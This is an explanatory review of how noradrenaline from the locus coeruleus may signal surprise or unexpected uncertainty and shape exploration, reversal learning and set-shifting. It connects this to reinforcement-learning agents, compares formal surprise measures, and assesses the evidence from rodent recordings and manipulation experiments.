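# Noradrenaline-like surprise signals, exploration and set-shifting in learning agents

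## The locus coeruleus, learning agents and changing rules

The locus coeruleus (LC) is a small cluster of neurons in the brainstem that produces most of the brain's noradrenaline. Noradrenaline, called norepinephrine in much American writing, is a neuromodulator, a chemical that changes how neurons respond and learn across much of the brain at once. Since the early 2000s, several neuroscientists have argued that the LC releases more noradrenaline when an animal's environment changes unexpectedly, and that this helps the animal drop an old habit and find out what works now.

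A learning agent here is any animal or program that uses rewards to improve its choices. Designers of such programs have borrowed the idea of a surprise signal, a number that rises when observations fit the agent's current model badly. They use it to make the agent explore more, learn faster or attend to other features. Whether brains work this way and whether programs benefit from it are separate questions, but both require the same background: a little anatomy, two formulas and two laboratory tasks.

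### A small nucleus with long axons

Su, Kosillo and colleagues (2026), in *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons*, counted about 1,500 noradrenaline neurons in the LC on each side of the mouse brain. Estimates for humans range from 20,000 to 98,000, which Holland, Robbins and Rowe (2021), in *The role of noradrenaline in cognition and cognitive disorders*, attribute to differences in tissue preparation and counting methods. In both species, the cells are very few for the amount of brain they reach. Su and colleagues reconstructed 132 of the mouse neurons and found that a single cell's axon (its output fibre, including all branches) averaged 34 centimetres in length, with the longest reaching 70. Together, the cells sent dense axons to every region except the striatum, a deep structure that gets plenty of dopamine instead.

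That reach long encouraged researchers to see the LC as one uniform broadcaster. *Neuropeptides as transmitters and regulators of the locus coeruleus noradrenergic system* (Becker, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how they have come to see it instead as specialised groups of cells with different targets. According to Holland and colleagues, moderate amounts of noradrenaline act mainly on one family of receptors (alpha-2), while larger amounts, such as those released under stress, also engage the alpha-1 and beta families. More noradrenaline can therefore have a different or even opposite effect, which complicates every experiment that raises or lowers it with a drug.

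LC neurons fire in two broad patterns. Tonic activity is the slowly varying background rate, which Becker and colleagues put at one to two spikes per second at baseline and five to six during stress or anxiety. This rate closely follows wakefulness. *Differential locus coeruleus–hippocampus interactions during offline states* reports 1.7 spikes per second in waking rats, 0.5 in non-REM sleep and almost none in REM sleep. Phasic activity consists of brief bursts, at up to 15 spikes per second, tied to particular events. Holland and colleagues recount that monkeys doing a visual task showed these bursts after relevant stimuli but not after distractors, and that the monkeys became distractible and made more errors when their tonic rate was high. The two patterns may be parts of a continuum rather than separate modes.

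A burst of LC firing does not by itself show that the rules have changed. Su and colleagues recorded 241 LC neurons in mice, and 240 of them fired faster in the 300 milliseconds after a "go" cue, a familiar part of every trial. Showing that the LC signals surprise therefore requires finding something beyond this routine response.

### A learner in two formulas

The simplest learning agent keeps one number for each option, written Q, as its estimate of the reward that option brings. After each choice it corrects the estimate for the option it chose:

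Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward received. The difference r − Q is the reward prediction error, which is positive when the reward is larger than the estimate and negative when it is smaller. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error added to the estimate. With α = 0.1, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.55 after a reward of 1 and drops to 0.45 after a reward of 0.

The agent then needs a way to turn estimates into choices. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, pair the update with the softmax rule, which gives option k the probability

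p(k) = exp(βQ(k)) / Σ exp(βQ(i))

where the sum runs over all the options. The inverse temperature β fixes how strongly choices follow the estimates. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows without limit it always takes the option with the highest estimate. A cruder alternative is epsilon-greedy choice, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as taking the best-looking action with probability 1 − ε and a random one with probability ε, however good or bad the alternatives look.

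Wilson and Collins illustrate the formulas with two slot machines, one that pays out on 80 per cent of plays and one that pays out on 20 per cent. An agent that has learned these values correctly picks the better machine only 65 per cent of the time with β = 1, and 95 per cent of the time with β = 5. In the first running example, the two probabilities then swap without warning. The swap is a contingency change, meaning an unannounced change in which stimuli or actions lead to reward. Su and colleagues gave mice a task of this kind. The mice licked a left or a right tube for water over a few hundred trials a day while the reward probabilities changed in blocks.

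The swap is hard for the agent to learn for two reasons. A single missing reward is weak evidence of a swap, because the good machine already failed on one play in five. The update rule also corrects only the estimate for the machine just played. Plays of the old favourite pull its estimate from 0.8 towards the new true value of 0.2, but the estimate for the neglected machine stays at 0.2. With α = 0.1, ten plays of the old favourite lower its estimate to 0.41 on average, and an agent with β = 5 then still picks it about three times in four. Further losses make the agent roughly indifferent between the two machines, but it can learn that the other one has become the good one only by playing it.

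Adjusting either setting could help here, but would make the agent do worse in stable stretches. A learning rate of 0.5 would cut the old estimate to about 0.28 in three plays, but it would also make the agent overreact to luck. Its estimate for a machine that pays 80 per cent of the time would fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.23, against 0.09 when α is 0.1. A lower β would make the agent try the neglected machine sooner, but also waste plays while nothing is changing. With correct estimates, the agent earns 0.59 per play at β = 1 and 0.77 at β = 5. No fixed pair of values is best both before and after a swap, so the agent could benefit from a signal that shifts the settings when a change has probably happened and lets them return afterwards.

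### Bowls, odours and cards

In the two-option task, the agent always knows what it is choosing between. Often the harder problem is working out which features of the options matter, as in the second running example, a digging task for rodents. The review *Characterizing cognitive aging of working memory and executive function in animal models* credits Birrell and Brown with designing this task, which adapts a monkey task to use rodents' readiness to dig for food.

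On each trial the animal faces two bowls and may dig in one. The bowls differ along two stimulus dimensions, odour and digging medium, and only one of these predicts where the food is. Nigro, Tortorelli and colleagues (2026), in *Locus coeruleus modulation of prefrontal dynamics during attentional switching in mice*, ran five stages in a single day. A mouse moved to the next stage after digging in the correct bowl six times in a row. They also hid food under a mesh in the wrong bowl so that mice couldn't choose by the smell of food. The table follows their order of stages and gives their trial counts. The example materials come from a rat version of the task in Ouhaz, Perry and colleagues (2022), *Mediodorsal Thalamus Is Critical for Updating during Extradimensional Shifts But Not Reversals*.

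| Stage | What the animal meets | Bowl with food (example) | Mean trials to criterion, mice of Nigro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple discrimination | Coarse or fine tea, no added odour | Coarse tea | 12 |
| Compound discrimination | The same tea, scented at random with cinnamon or ginger | Coarse tea | 7 |
| Reversal | The same materials | Fine tea | 20 |
| Intradimensional shift | Sand or grit, scented with sage or paprika | Sand | 10 |
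| Extradimensional shift | Coarse or fine shavings, scented with turmeric or cloves | Turmeric | 17 |

In a reversal, the rewarded and unrewarded options swap and nothing else changes, much as with the slot machines. An intradimensional shift brings new stimuli but keeps the same relevant dimension, so if the medium predicted food before, it still does. An extradimensional shift also brings new stimuli, but the dimension that the animal had learned to ignore now predicts food. Moving attention from one dimension to another in this way is called set-shifting.

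The most important comparison is between the two shifts. Both replace every stimulus, so novelty alone cannot explain why the mice needed 17 trials for the extradimensional shift and 10 for the intradimensional one. The usual interpretation is that they had learned to attend to the medium in general, which helped with sand and grit but hindered them when odour became the relevant dimension. However, every mouse went from medium to odour, so part of the gap could arise because these odours were harder to learn. Ouhaz and colleagues guarded against this by counterbalancing the dimensions across rats, and their healthy rats also found the extradimensional shift harder.

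Reversals took the mice about as long as extradimensional shifts, but the two depend on different parts of the brain. *Characterizing cognitive aging of working memory and executive function in animal models* reviews rodent work in which damage to the medial prefrontal cortex impaired extradimensional shifts, while damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a neighbouring region, impaired reversals. Applying a result about one kind of rule change to the other therefore requires further evidence.

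An animal perseverates when it keeps following the old rule after that rule has stopped working. In the last row of the table, that would mean choosing a bowl by its shavings and ignoring the turmeric. An animal that abandons the old rule at once but then digs at random also needs many trials, so perseveration is not the only cause of slow learning.

The human counterpart is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Four key cards stay in view, showing one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The participant matches each new card to one of them and learns only whether the match was right. In the version that *Relatively independent inhibitory control and cognitive flexibility deficits on the WCST* describes, the hidden rule starts as colour, changes to shape after ten correct matches in a row, and later changes to number, each time without notice. Testers count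 perseverative errors, which *Subdomains of executive function correlate with accuracy on a change detection task* defines as sorting by a wrong rule despite feedback that it is wrong. Only the feedback can reveal a new rule, because the cards never change in kind, whereas the unfamiliar materials in the digging task also hint to the animal that something is different.

### Two meanings of "dimensionality"

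Papers on this subject use the word "dimension" in two senses, sometimes on the same page. Here it mainly means a kind of feature, such as odour or colour. Each dimension has an attention weight, which is how much it counts in the agent's predictions and learning. A mouse that shifts from medium to odour has changed its attention weights, though it may still be attending to only one dimension.

In the other sense, used in analysing neural recordings, the dimensionality of a population is the number of independent patterns in its activity. If a hundred neurons always rise and fall together, their activity has one dimension. A common measure is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one independent pattern. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* explains that the ratio ranges from 1, when a single pattern holds all the variance, to M, when M patterns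 share it equally. Three patterns with variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5. The raw ratio also depends on how many neurons the experimenters recorded, as *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* points out, so comparisons between recordings need a correction.

Nigro and colleagues use both senses of "dimension". Their mice switch between perceptual dimensions, and their analysis reduces the activity of prefrontal neurons to a few components. Neither sense implies the other. When a brain narrows its attention to a single stimulus dimension, its neurons could show either more or fewer independent patterns of activity.

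### A chain of three steps

The proposal that links the LC to flexible behaviour has three steps. First, the brain or program detects that a change has probably occurred. A global signal, which in the brain would be noradrenaline, then rises. Finally, the signal changes some setting of the learner, such as α, β or the attention weights.

Lee, Liebana and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, turned this into a method for designing agents. They combined earlier theory that noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty, roughly the doubt about whether the current context still holds, with the neuroscientist Kenji Doya's idea that it acts on the inverse temperature, β. Their agent estimates its uncertainty and sets β to the inverse of the average, so more doubt makes its choices more random. They chose this direction based on tonic noradrenaline, whereas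 Doya had argued from phasic bursts, which accompany focused, less random behaviour.

The signal can also act on gain, the steepness of a unit's response to its input. Wainstein, Whyte and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence from pupillometry, fMRI, and RNN modelling shows that gain neuromodulation mediates*, trained 50 small neural networks to report which of two gradually changing inputs was stronger. They then let gain rise whenever a network's output became uncertain, and the networks switched their answer earlier. This shows that uncertainty can speed up switching by raising gain when that link is built in. However, the trained networks were already 97 per cent accurate before gain varied, so they did not need the signal in order to switch.

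Each step can fail separately. A learner may attribute a run of losses to bad luck, in which case nothing further happens. It may register the change while the global signal stays flat, or the signal may rise for an unrelated reason, such as stress or a go cue. The signal may also rise on time but act on the wrong setting. If β drops in a mouse at the extradimensional shift, the mouse will dig more randomly, but this does not by itself direct its attention to odour. A fault at any of these steps could produce a high trial count.

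## How surprise is defined and computed

The first step in that chain, detecting a change, requires inference. A loss on the 80 per cent slot machine may be bad luck, which the agent should ignore, or a sign that the machines have swapped, which it should act on. Telling these cases apart is the noise-versus-change problem, and definitions of surprise differ mainly in how well they handle it.

The theory that noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty comes from *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention* (Yu and Dayan, 2005), which also proposed that acetylcholine, another neuromodulator, signals expected uncertainty. Expected uncertainty is known unreliability within a familiar context, while unexpected uncertainty is doubt about the context itself. For example, someone who checks the weather forecast knows that it is sometimes wrong, and that usual error rate is expected uncertainty.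 If the forecasts suddenly become much worse, perhaps because El Niño has set in, the person has reason to doubt the forecast itself, and this doubt is unexpected uncertainty.

### Coloured arrows and a hidden context

The model performs an extended version of the Posner task, a standard test of attention in which a cue indicates where a target will probably appear. People respond faster when the cue is right than when it is wrong, and psychologists call the difference the validity effect.

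In the extended task, the subject sees several arrows of different colours, each pointing left or right. A light then comes on at one side, and the subject must respond immediately. The arrow of one colour predicts the side of the light with a fixed probability, called the cue validity, while the other arrows point at random. The relevant colour and its validity make up the context, and the subject has to infer both from the arrows and lights. The context lasts for many trials, and then the experimenter changes it without warning.

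A perfect learner would have to weigh every combination of colour and validity, along with every trial on which the last change could have happened. Yu and Dayan judged this too costly for a brain, so their learner holds a single working hypothesis. It stores the colour it currently trusts, that colour's estimated validity, its confidence that the colour is the right one, and the number of trials since it adopted the colour. Two of these numbers define the chemical signals:

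ACh = 1 − estimated cue validity

NE = 1 − confidence in the current colour

The acetylcholine signal (ACh) is the estimated chance that the trusted arrow will mislead. The noradrenaline signal (NE) is the probability that the learner is trusting the wrong arrow. When the trusted arrow and the light agree, the learner becomes more confident that it is trusting the right colour and raises its estimate of the arrow's validity, the share of trials in the current context on which the arrow was right. In simulations, this approximation performed nearly as well as the perfect learner.

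### When a mismatch counts as a change

When the arrow and the light disagree, the learner compares two explanations. If it trusts the right colour, the arrow has misled it by chance, and the joint probability of these two things is (1 − NE) × ACh. If it trusts the wrong colour, the arrow means nothing and points to the wrong side half the time, which gives NE × 0.5. The learner infers a context change when the second number is larger, and rearranging that condition gives the model's central rule:

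NE > ACh / (0.5 + ACh)

In this rule, NE is the learner's doubt before the mismatch. Crossing the threshold means the mismatch has made a change more likely than not.

The threshold depends on how unreliable the learner believes the arrow is. It is about 0.02 when ACh is 0.01, so very little prior doubt is enough, and it rises to 0.23 at an ACh of 0.15 and 0.375 at 0.30. Each mismatch multiplies the odds that the colour is wrong by 0.5/ACh. If the learner starts with a doubt of 1 per cent and its ACh stays fixed, it needs two mismatches in a row to infer a change when ACh is 0.01, four when it is 0.15 and nine when it is 0.30. An animal that knows its cue is unreliable should therefore tolerate far more failures before abandoning it.

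After inferring a change, the model waits ten trials before it picks a new colour, and it starts again with NE at 0.3. It also infers a change when ACh passes a fixed ceiling, whatever the level of NE. Yu and Dayan describe this second route as an assumption that still needs testing.

The simulation ran for 600 trials with five colours and three contexts, in which the relevant arrow misled on 1, 30 and 15 per cent of trials respectively. ACh settled near the true rate in each context. NE stayed low within contexts and rose sharply after each change. It also rose occasionally after a chance run of misleading arrows, mostly when the cue was unreliable, so even the intact model did not fully separate noise from change.

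### Lowering the signals in simulation

Yu and Dayan then weakened each signal and replayed the same 600 trials. With NE halved, the model perseverated, detecting the first change late and missing the second. Its ACh rose gradually in the last block because the model attributed the growing number of mismatches to an unreliable cue. With ACh halved, the model often treated ordinary misleading trials as signs of a new context.

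Cutting both signals by half did less harm than cutting either alone, and the threshold rule explains why. With an arrow that misleads 30 per cent of the time, the intact learner needs a true doubt of 0.375 before a mismatch makes it infer a change. If depletion simply halves a signal, depleting NE raises this threshold to 0.75, while depleting ACh lowers it to 0.23. Depleting both gives 0.46, which is closer to normal. The doubly depleted model still raised more false alarms than the intact one, and its ACh no longer tracked the cue's reliability.

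Some animal evidence supports this interaction. Yu and Dayan cite work by Susan Sara and colleagues in which clonidine, a drug that lowers noradrenaline, relieved learning and memory deficits caused by damage to the acetylcholine system.

Later evidence linking low noradrenaline to perseveration is mixed. In *The Projection-Specific Noradrenergic Modulation of Perseverative Spatial Behavior in Adult Male Rats*, Kabanova, Fedorov and Eschenko (2024) altered the activity of LC neurons and then moved the rewards in a maze. Rats with less noradrenaline in the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region, kept entering arms that no longer held food, but suppressing noradrenaline throughout the brain reduced perseveration. A model with one global noradrenaline signal can't produce both results. Yu and Dayan had defended the single signal partly by arguing that LC neurons behave much alike, a view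 that has since weakened.

### The idazoxan maze experiment

The model's main behavioural evidence on noradrenaline comes from an experiment that Valérie Devauges and Susan Sara published in 1990. Rats first learned to use spatial cues to get through a linear maze. The experimenters then changed the rule without warning so that visual cues showed the way. Some rats received idazoxan, which blocks alpha-2 receptors and so increases noradrenaline release. These rats reached the criterion of at most one error over two consecutive days considerably sooner than rats given saline. The review *Neuroprotection in late life attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder* notes that the drug helped only at the change from spatial to visual cues, which suggests it did not improve learning in general.

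To imitate this, Yu and Dayan gave simulated rats five sessions with one predictive cue and then 18 with another, with five trials in each session. The cue was right 95 per cent of the time. The simulated rats assumed that the context changes about once in 10,000 trials, which made them slow to accept a change. Raising NE by 10 per cent partly offset this caution, and the treated group switched considerably faster. Yu and Dayan point out that the same increase could be harmful in other circumstances, because it makes an animal more likely to infer changes that haven't happened.

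The match is only qualitative. Any model in which the drug weakens an old habit would predict faster switching, so the result is little evidence that noradrenaline signals uncertainty about context specifically.

Similar experiments gave the opposite result. In *Systemic idazoxan impairs performance in a non-reversal shift test*, Rowe and colleagues (1996) trained hungry rats in an alley where spatial and visual cues were always present. The relevant cues changed from visual to spatial in one experiment and from spatial to visual in the other. Idazoxan did not affect the original learning but impaired both shifts, including the one in the same direction as in Devauges and Sara's maze. Rowe and colleagues concluded that the drug had narrowed the rats' attention. Holland and colleagues add that atipamezole, another alpha-2 blocker, improved set-shifting in a different rodent experiment. Because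 alpha-2 blockers have helped in some tasks and harmed in others, the maze experiment alone is weak support for the theory.

### Doubt without exploration, and a faster signal

Yu and Dayan's model has no exploration and no equivalent of the inverse temperature β. On every trial the light shows which arrows were right, whatever the subject does, so the learner never has to try an unpromising option to learn its value. When NE rises, the learner relies less on the arrow it trusts and is readier to replace it. The model assumes the validity effect is proportional to (1 − ACh)(1 − NE), so either kind of uncertainty reduces the advantage of a correct cue.

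The link to exploration came from other researchers. Marius Usher and colleagues associated tonic noradrenaline with exploration in 1999, an idea Yu and Dayan call closely related to their own. Lee and colleagues later connected uncertainty and exploration directly by making uncertainty lower β in their agent. This link needs its own justification, because an animal can become convinced that the rule has changed without choosing at random.

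The 2005 model also works too slowly to explain phasic bursts. Its NE signal builds up over trials, whereas a burst of LC firing lasts a fraction of a second. Yu and Dayan did not model the bursts, but suggested that they act as an interrupt, signalling an unexpected change of state within a familiar context. They developed this idea in a 2006 paper on phasic noradrenaline. In the arrow task, the slow signal concerns which colour predicts the light. An interrupt would mark the light coming on, when the subject has to stop waiting and respond even though no rule has changed.

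On this reading, the bursts that Su and colleagues recorded after go cues could fit the theory, provided the mice could not predict exactly when the cue would come. This reading also makes the theory harder to refute, since bursts after a familiar cue and bursts after a rule change would both support it. To test the theory usefully, researchers must specify in advance which event is unexpected and by how much, which requires a formula for surprise.

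### Other ways to measure surprise

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) sorts 18 formulas for surprise by what they measure: a wrong prediction, the chance that the environment has changed, a mismatch corrected for the learner's confidence, or the size of the resulting change in belief. Some models instead use conflict between responses or a falling reward rate as the trigger, and some artificial agents use disagreement within an ensemble of networks or the entropy of their outputs.

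The simplest measure of surprise is the unsigned prediction error, |r − Q|, which is the absolute value of the reward prediction error. The agent can compute it from the reward and its existing value estimate, but it doesn't account for how much the option's rewards usually vary.

Yu and Dayan's earlier paper *Expected and Unexpected Uncertainty* (2002) dealt with this by dividing the prediction error by its expected standard deviation. NE was this scaled error, and the learner inferred an abrupt change whenever NE passed a threshold. With NE set to zero, the learner performed normally while the environment was stable, but abrupt changes raised its average error to more than ten times that of the intact model.

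Shannon surprise is a measure from information theory. If the learner gave an outcome probability p, its surprise is −log₂ p bits. An outcome with a probability of one half carries 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 carries about 6.6. Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, object that improbable events often surprise nobody. For example, a driver is very unlikely to park beside a green BMW with a 5 on its number plate, but doing so violates no expectation the driver had.

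Their alternative, confidence-corrected surprise, takes into account how committed the learner is to its belief. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between what the learner believed before the outcome and what a naive observer would believe after seeing that outcome alone. In one of their examples, two colleagues each give a candidate for chief executive a 25 per cent chance, but one strongly favours a rival and the other has no opinion. If the candidate wins, Shannon surprise is the same for both, but confidence-corrected surprise is higher for the colleague who favoured the rival.

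Bayes-factor surprise is aimed directly at the noise-versus-change problem. Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, define it as

S = P(outcome if a change has just happened) / P(outcome if nothing has changed)

The numerator uses the learner's prior belief, the one it would hold in a completely new context, and the denominator uses its current belief. If changes happen with probability h on each trial, the probability that one has just happened is

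P(change) = mS / (1 + mS), where m = h / (1 − h)

Liakoni and colleagues proved that this ratio appears in the exact Bayesian solution whenever an environment stays fixed between abrupt, independent changes. The ideal learner then updates its old belief with the new outcome and mixes the result with a fresh belief based on that outcome alone, giving the fresh belief a weight of P(change).

### One loss on two machines

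Suppose that a change happens on 2 per cent of trials, so m is 0.0204, and that the learner expects to lose half the time on a changed machine. If it loses once on a machine that has been paying out 80 per cent of the time, the Bayes factor is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which gives a change probability of about 5 per cent. If the machine had been paying out 99 per cent of the time, the same loss would give a Bayes factor of 0.5/0.01 = 50 and a change probability of about 50 per cent.

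The measures also differ in a third case. Suppose the 80 per cent machine also jams on 1 per cent of plays, paying nothing, and the learner knows that jams are equally common before and after a change. A jam is then rare but gives no information about the rule. The table compares the three cases. The confidence-corrected figures assume that the learner began with no opinion about the payout rate and has since seen 98 plays without a jam.

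| Measure | Loss, 80% machine | Loss, 99% machine | Jam, 80% machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned prediction error | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Prediction error / standard deviation | 2.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Shannon surprise (bits) | 2.3 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Confidence-corrected surprise (natural-log units) | 2.7 | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| Bayes-factor surprise | 2.5 | 50 | 1 |
| Probability of a change | 5% | 50% | 2% |

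The unsigned prediction error performs worst because it is nearly as large for a loss on the 80 per cent machine as for a loss on the 99 per cent machine. A threshold set to detect the second loss will therefore nearly be reached on about one in five plays of the 80 per cent machine. Scaling the error corrects this by accounting for known noise, but a jam still produces the same scaled error as an ordinary loss because both pay nothing.

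Shannon surprise distinguishes the two losses, but it gives the jam the same 6.6 bits as the loss on the 99 per cent machine. The jam leaves the chance of a change at its usual 2 per cent, while that loss raises it to about 50 per cent. An agent that explored whenever Shannon surprise was high would explore after every jam.

Confidence-corrected surprise ranks the three cases correctly, but its size is hard to interpret. A *win* on the 99 per cent machine scores 2.9, slightly more than a loss on the 80 per cent machine. This is because the learner is so sure of the 99 per cent machine that its belief differs greatly from anything a naive observer could conclude from a single play. A fixed threshold for surprise would therefore make little sense across machines. Faraji and colleagues instead use surprise to set how far the belief may move towards the new evidence.

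Surprise can also depend on how much experience the learner has. If the learner had estimated the 80 per cent payout from only eight plays, a loss would score 1.9 instead of 2.7 on the confidence-corrected measure. Bayesian surprise, the divergence between the learner's beliefs before and after an outcome, falls with experience if the learner doesn't allow for changes in the payout rate. It drops from 0.22 after eight plays to 0.02 after 98, because one more loss hardly changes a well-supported belief. The Bayes factor is 2.5 in both cases. Whether a brain signal grew, shrank or stayed level as an animal gained experience would therefore help show which definition it fits.

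In many experiments, however, researchers can't distinguish between the definitions. Modirshanechi and colleagues proved that Shannon and Bayes-factor surprise rank outcomes identically when the learner expects every outcome to be equally likely after a change. The machines without jams meet this condition because wins and losses are equally likely on an altered machine. Nearly all the kinds of experiment they tabulated also met it, including reversal tasks with two options. If a neuron's firing rises with Shannon surprise in such a task, it also rises with Bayes-factor surprise, so the experimenter can't tell whether the neuron responds to improbable outcomes or to probable changes.

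### What the learner has to assume

If the learner starts out certain that nothing has changed, the probability that a change has happened at some point rises to 15 per cent after two losses in a row on the 80 per cent machine, 34 per cent after three and 58 per cent after four. This probability is closer to Yu and Dayan's NE than the Bayes factor is, since NE is doubt carried over from trial to trial, while the Bayes factor measures one outcome at a time. A neuron that tracked the probability would fire more and more through a run of losses, whereas one that tracked the Bayes factor could respond strongly to a single telling outcome and then go quiet.

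All these figures depend on what the learner assumes about change. If it expected changes on 10 per cent of trials, a single loss on the 80 per cent machine would imply a 22 per cent chance that a change had occurred. If it expected changes on only 2 per cent of trials but knew that a change always swaps the two machines, it would expect to lose 80 per cent of the time after a swap, and the same loss would imply a 7.5 per cent chance of a change. How well the Bayes factor separates noise from change depends on how closely these assumptions match the environment.

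Faraji and colleagues designed their method to work without knowing how often changes occur. They tested it on a task in which a simulated learner estimates the average of a series of noisy numbers, and that average jumps about once every 15 samples. Letting surprise set the learning rate gave smaller errors than the best fixed rate and came close to an approximate Bayesian method that used the frequency of changes. The Bayesian method did significantly better only when changes were very rare, at about one per 100 samples, because the surprise-driven learner kept overreacting to noise.

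Animals can also learn how often changes happen, which makes the two kinds of uncertainty harder to separate. Yu and Dayan acknowledge that, with enough exposure and a richer internal model, an animal can come to expect what was once unexpected. A mouse that has been through hundreds of swaps may treat the next one as routine. It could then take its first loss after a swap as stronger evidence of a change than a novice would, even though the swap violates its model of the task less.

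## What locus coeruleus neurons report when outcomes change

When the two slot machines swap, a learner is surprised both when the old favourite fails and when the neglected machine pays. The learner had given each outcome a 20 per cent chance, so a measure of surprise should be the same for both, but the reward prediction error is negative for the first and positive for the second. Recordings from the LC can therefore help distinguish a surprise signal from a reward signal, provided the experimenters examine both outcomes.

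The table gives the size of four possible signals in a learner that values the old favourite at 0.8 and the neglected machine at 0.2.

| Possible signal | Old favourite fails | Old favourite pays | Neglected machine pays | Neglected machine fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward prediction error | −0.8 | +0.2 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Unsigned prediction error | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shannon surprise (bits) | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
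| Response to any missing reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Even if LC activity matched one of the two surprise measures, that would not show that the LC broadcasts a single signal of unexpected uncertainty. Neurons that project to different targets would also have to carry the same signal, and it would have to track doubt about the rule, since improbable outcomes also occur when the rule has not changed.

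### Signed errors in the frontal cortex

Su and colleagues recorded 241 noradrenaline neurons from 19 mice in their two-tube task. They made these neurons sensitive to light so they could tell them apart from neighbouring cells. They then used a reinforcement-learning model of the mice's choices to estimate the expected value of each lick and, from that, the reward prediction error for each outcome.

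About 77 per cent of the neurons changed their firing with the outcome, in two main ways. Some fired more when water came, and fired less the more the mouse had expected it, which is the signed reward prediction error in the first row of the table. Others fired more when no water came, whatever the mouse had expected, as in the last row. Neither pattern signals surprise, because a surprise neuron would respond more when the 80 per cent option fails than when the 20 per cent option fails, and the second group did not.

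Neurons excited by reward also tended to lie higher and further forward in the LC than the other group, in the part that projects to the cortex. Su and colleagues confirmed this link by stimulating axons in the cortex and recording the spikes that travelled back to the cell bodies. The neurons they identified this way tended towards the prediction-error pattern. They also measured the activity of LC axons in the prelimbic cortex, a frontal region that mice need for this task, through an optic fibre in seven animals, and it tended towards the same pattern.

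This sign fits poorly with the surprise theory. The first evidence of a swap is usually that the tube the mouse had preferred gives no water, which is when a signed error is lowest. The frontal cortex would get its strongest LC input later, when the mouse tries the neglected tube and finds water. A learner could still use such a signal to raise its estimate of the new option's value, but the signal would be poorly suited to detecting the swap.

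The analysis could have missed some surprise neurons, though. It relates each neuron's firing to the outcome and the expected value. An unsigned surprise response rises with expected value after a loss and falls with it after a win, so the two effects would partly cancel if the regression fits a single slope for expected value. However, the example neuron that Su and colleagues show for the prediction-error pattern fired steadily more from the most negative errors to the most positive, without the increase at the negative end that an unsigned response would show.

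Other activity in the same mice looks more like a signal for flexible behaviour. In the half second after the go cue, neurons in the upper (dorsal) LC tended to fire more when the mouse switched tubes than when it stayed, while neurons in the lower (ventral) LC tended to fire more when it stayed. LC axons in the prelimbic cortex were also more active on switches. This roughly fits the idea that noradrenaline helps an animal drop its old choice. But mice also switch after a run of bad luck, even when the rule hasn't changed, and a correlation at the moment of choice can't show that the firing caused the switch.

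The background firing of LC neurons was faster in the two seconds before a go cue when the mouse then ignored the cue and licked neither tube. This effect was detectable in 46.5 per cent of individual neurons and was strongest in the ventral LC, whose axons run mainly to the brainstem and spinal cord. Recent rewards influenced whether a mouse responded at all, so this activity may reflect declining motivation more than doubt about which tube was better.

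The anatomical division in the LC seems to be a gradient with a lot of mixing. A neuron's position explained 15 per cent of the variation in how strongly its firing distinguished ignored cues from answered ones, and 17 per cent of the variation in how strongly it distinguished switches from stays. Predicting each neuron's response from those of its nearest neighbours explained less than 6 per cent of the variation for ignored cues and none for switches. The evidence still counts against a uniform broadcast, because the cortex-projecting neurons differed from the population as a whole in the signal that matters for learning.

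Su and colleagues propose that noradrenaline delivers a reward prediction error to the cortex, as dopamine does to the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum. In the two-formula learner, noradrenaline would then be part of the error term, r − Q. Under the surprise theory, it instead controls a setting such as α or β.

### Noradrenaline in the orbitofrontal cortex

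Recordings alone can't show whether an animal needs the signal. Alessandro Piccin and colleagues tested this in rats, focusing on the orbitofrontal cortex, where damage impairs reversals. According to Bordeaux Neurocampus' *Noradrenaline helps the brain switch behavioral strategies* (2026), they tracked noradrenaline signalling through an optic fibre and saw brief bursts after unexpected rewards during reversal learning. The size of the signal predicted how quickly a rat adjusted to the new rule. When the researchers disrupted the pathway from the LC to the orbitofrontal cortex, the rats took longer to adapt.

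This supports the second and third steps of the chain more strongly than the mouse recordings do, because interfering with the pathway changed behaviour. It provides less evidence about what the bursts encode, because an unexpected reward produces both a large positive prediction error and a large surprise, so it can't separate the first row of the table from the second or third. Withholding a reward that the rat expected would be more informative, since a dip in noradrenaline would point to a signed error and a burst would point to surprise.

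In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Orbitofrontal noradrenaline supports adaptive learning-rate adjustment in probabilistic reversal learning* (Plat, Chevallier and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which rewards were uncertain even under a stable rule. Across several levels of noise, a model with a fixed learning rate fit the rats' choices poorly. A better model kept running estimates of stochasticity (how noisy outcomes are under a given rule) and volatility (how readily the rule changes), and used both to adjust its learning rate. These estimates correspond loosely to expected and unexpected uncertainty.

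Noradrenaline release in the orbitofrontal cortex closely followed the model's volatility estimate around contingency changes. Disrupting the LC input impaired the rats' adjustment of their learning rate in the way the model predicted. According to IGF, the functional genomics institute in Montpellier where two of the researchers work, the disruption had no effect where the model predicted none. If it had merely made the rats sleepy or unmotivated, it should have impaired them more generally.

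Of the recordings discussed here, these come closest to what Yu and Dayan described, because the signal followed estimated change in a task that also contained plenty of ordinary noise. But volatility is a belief about how changeable the world is, while Yu and Dayan's NE is the probability that the current context is wrong. The two usually rise together after a reversal. Models of this kind also tend to infer volatility from recent prediction errors, so a neural signal that follows either volatility or prediction errors will often follow both.

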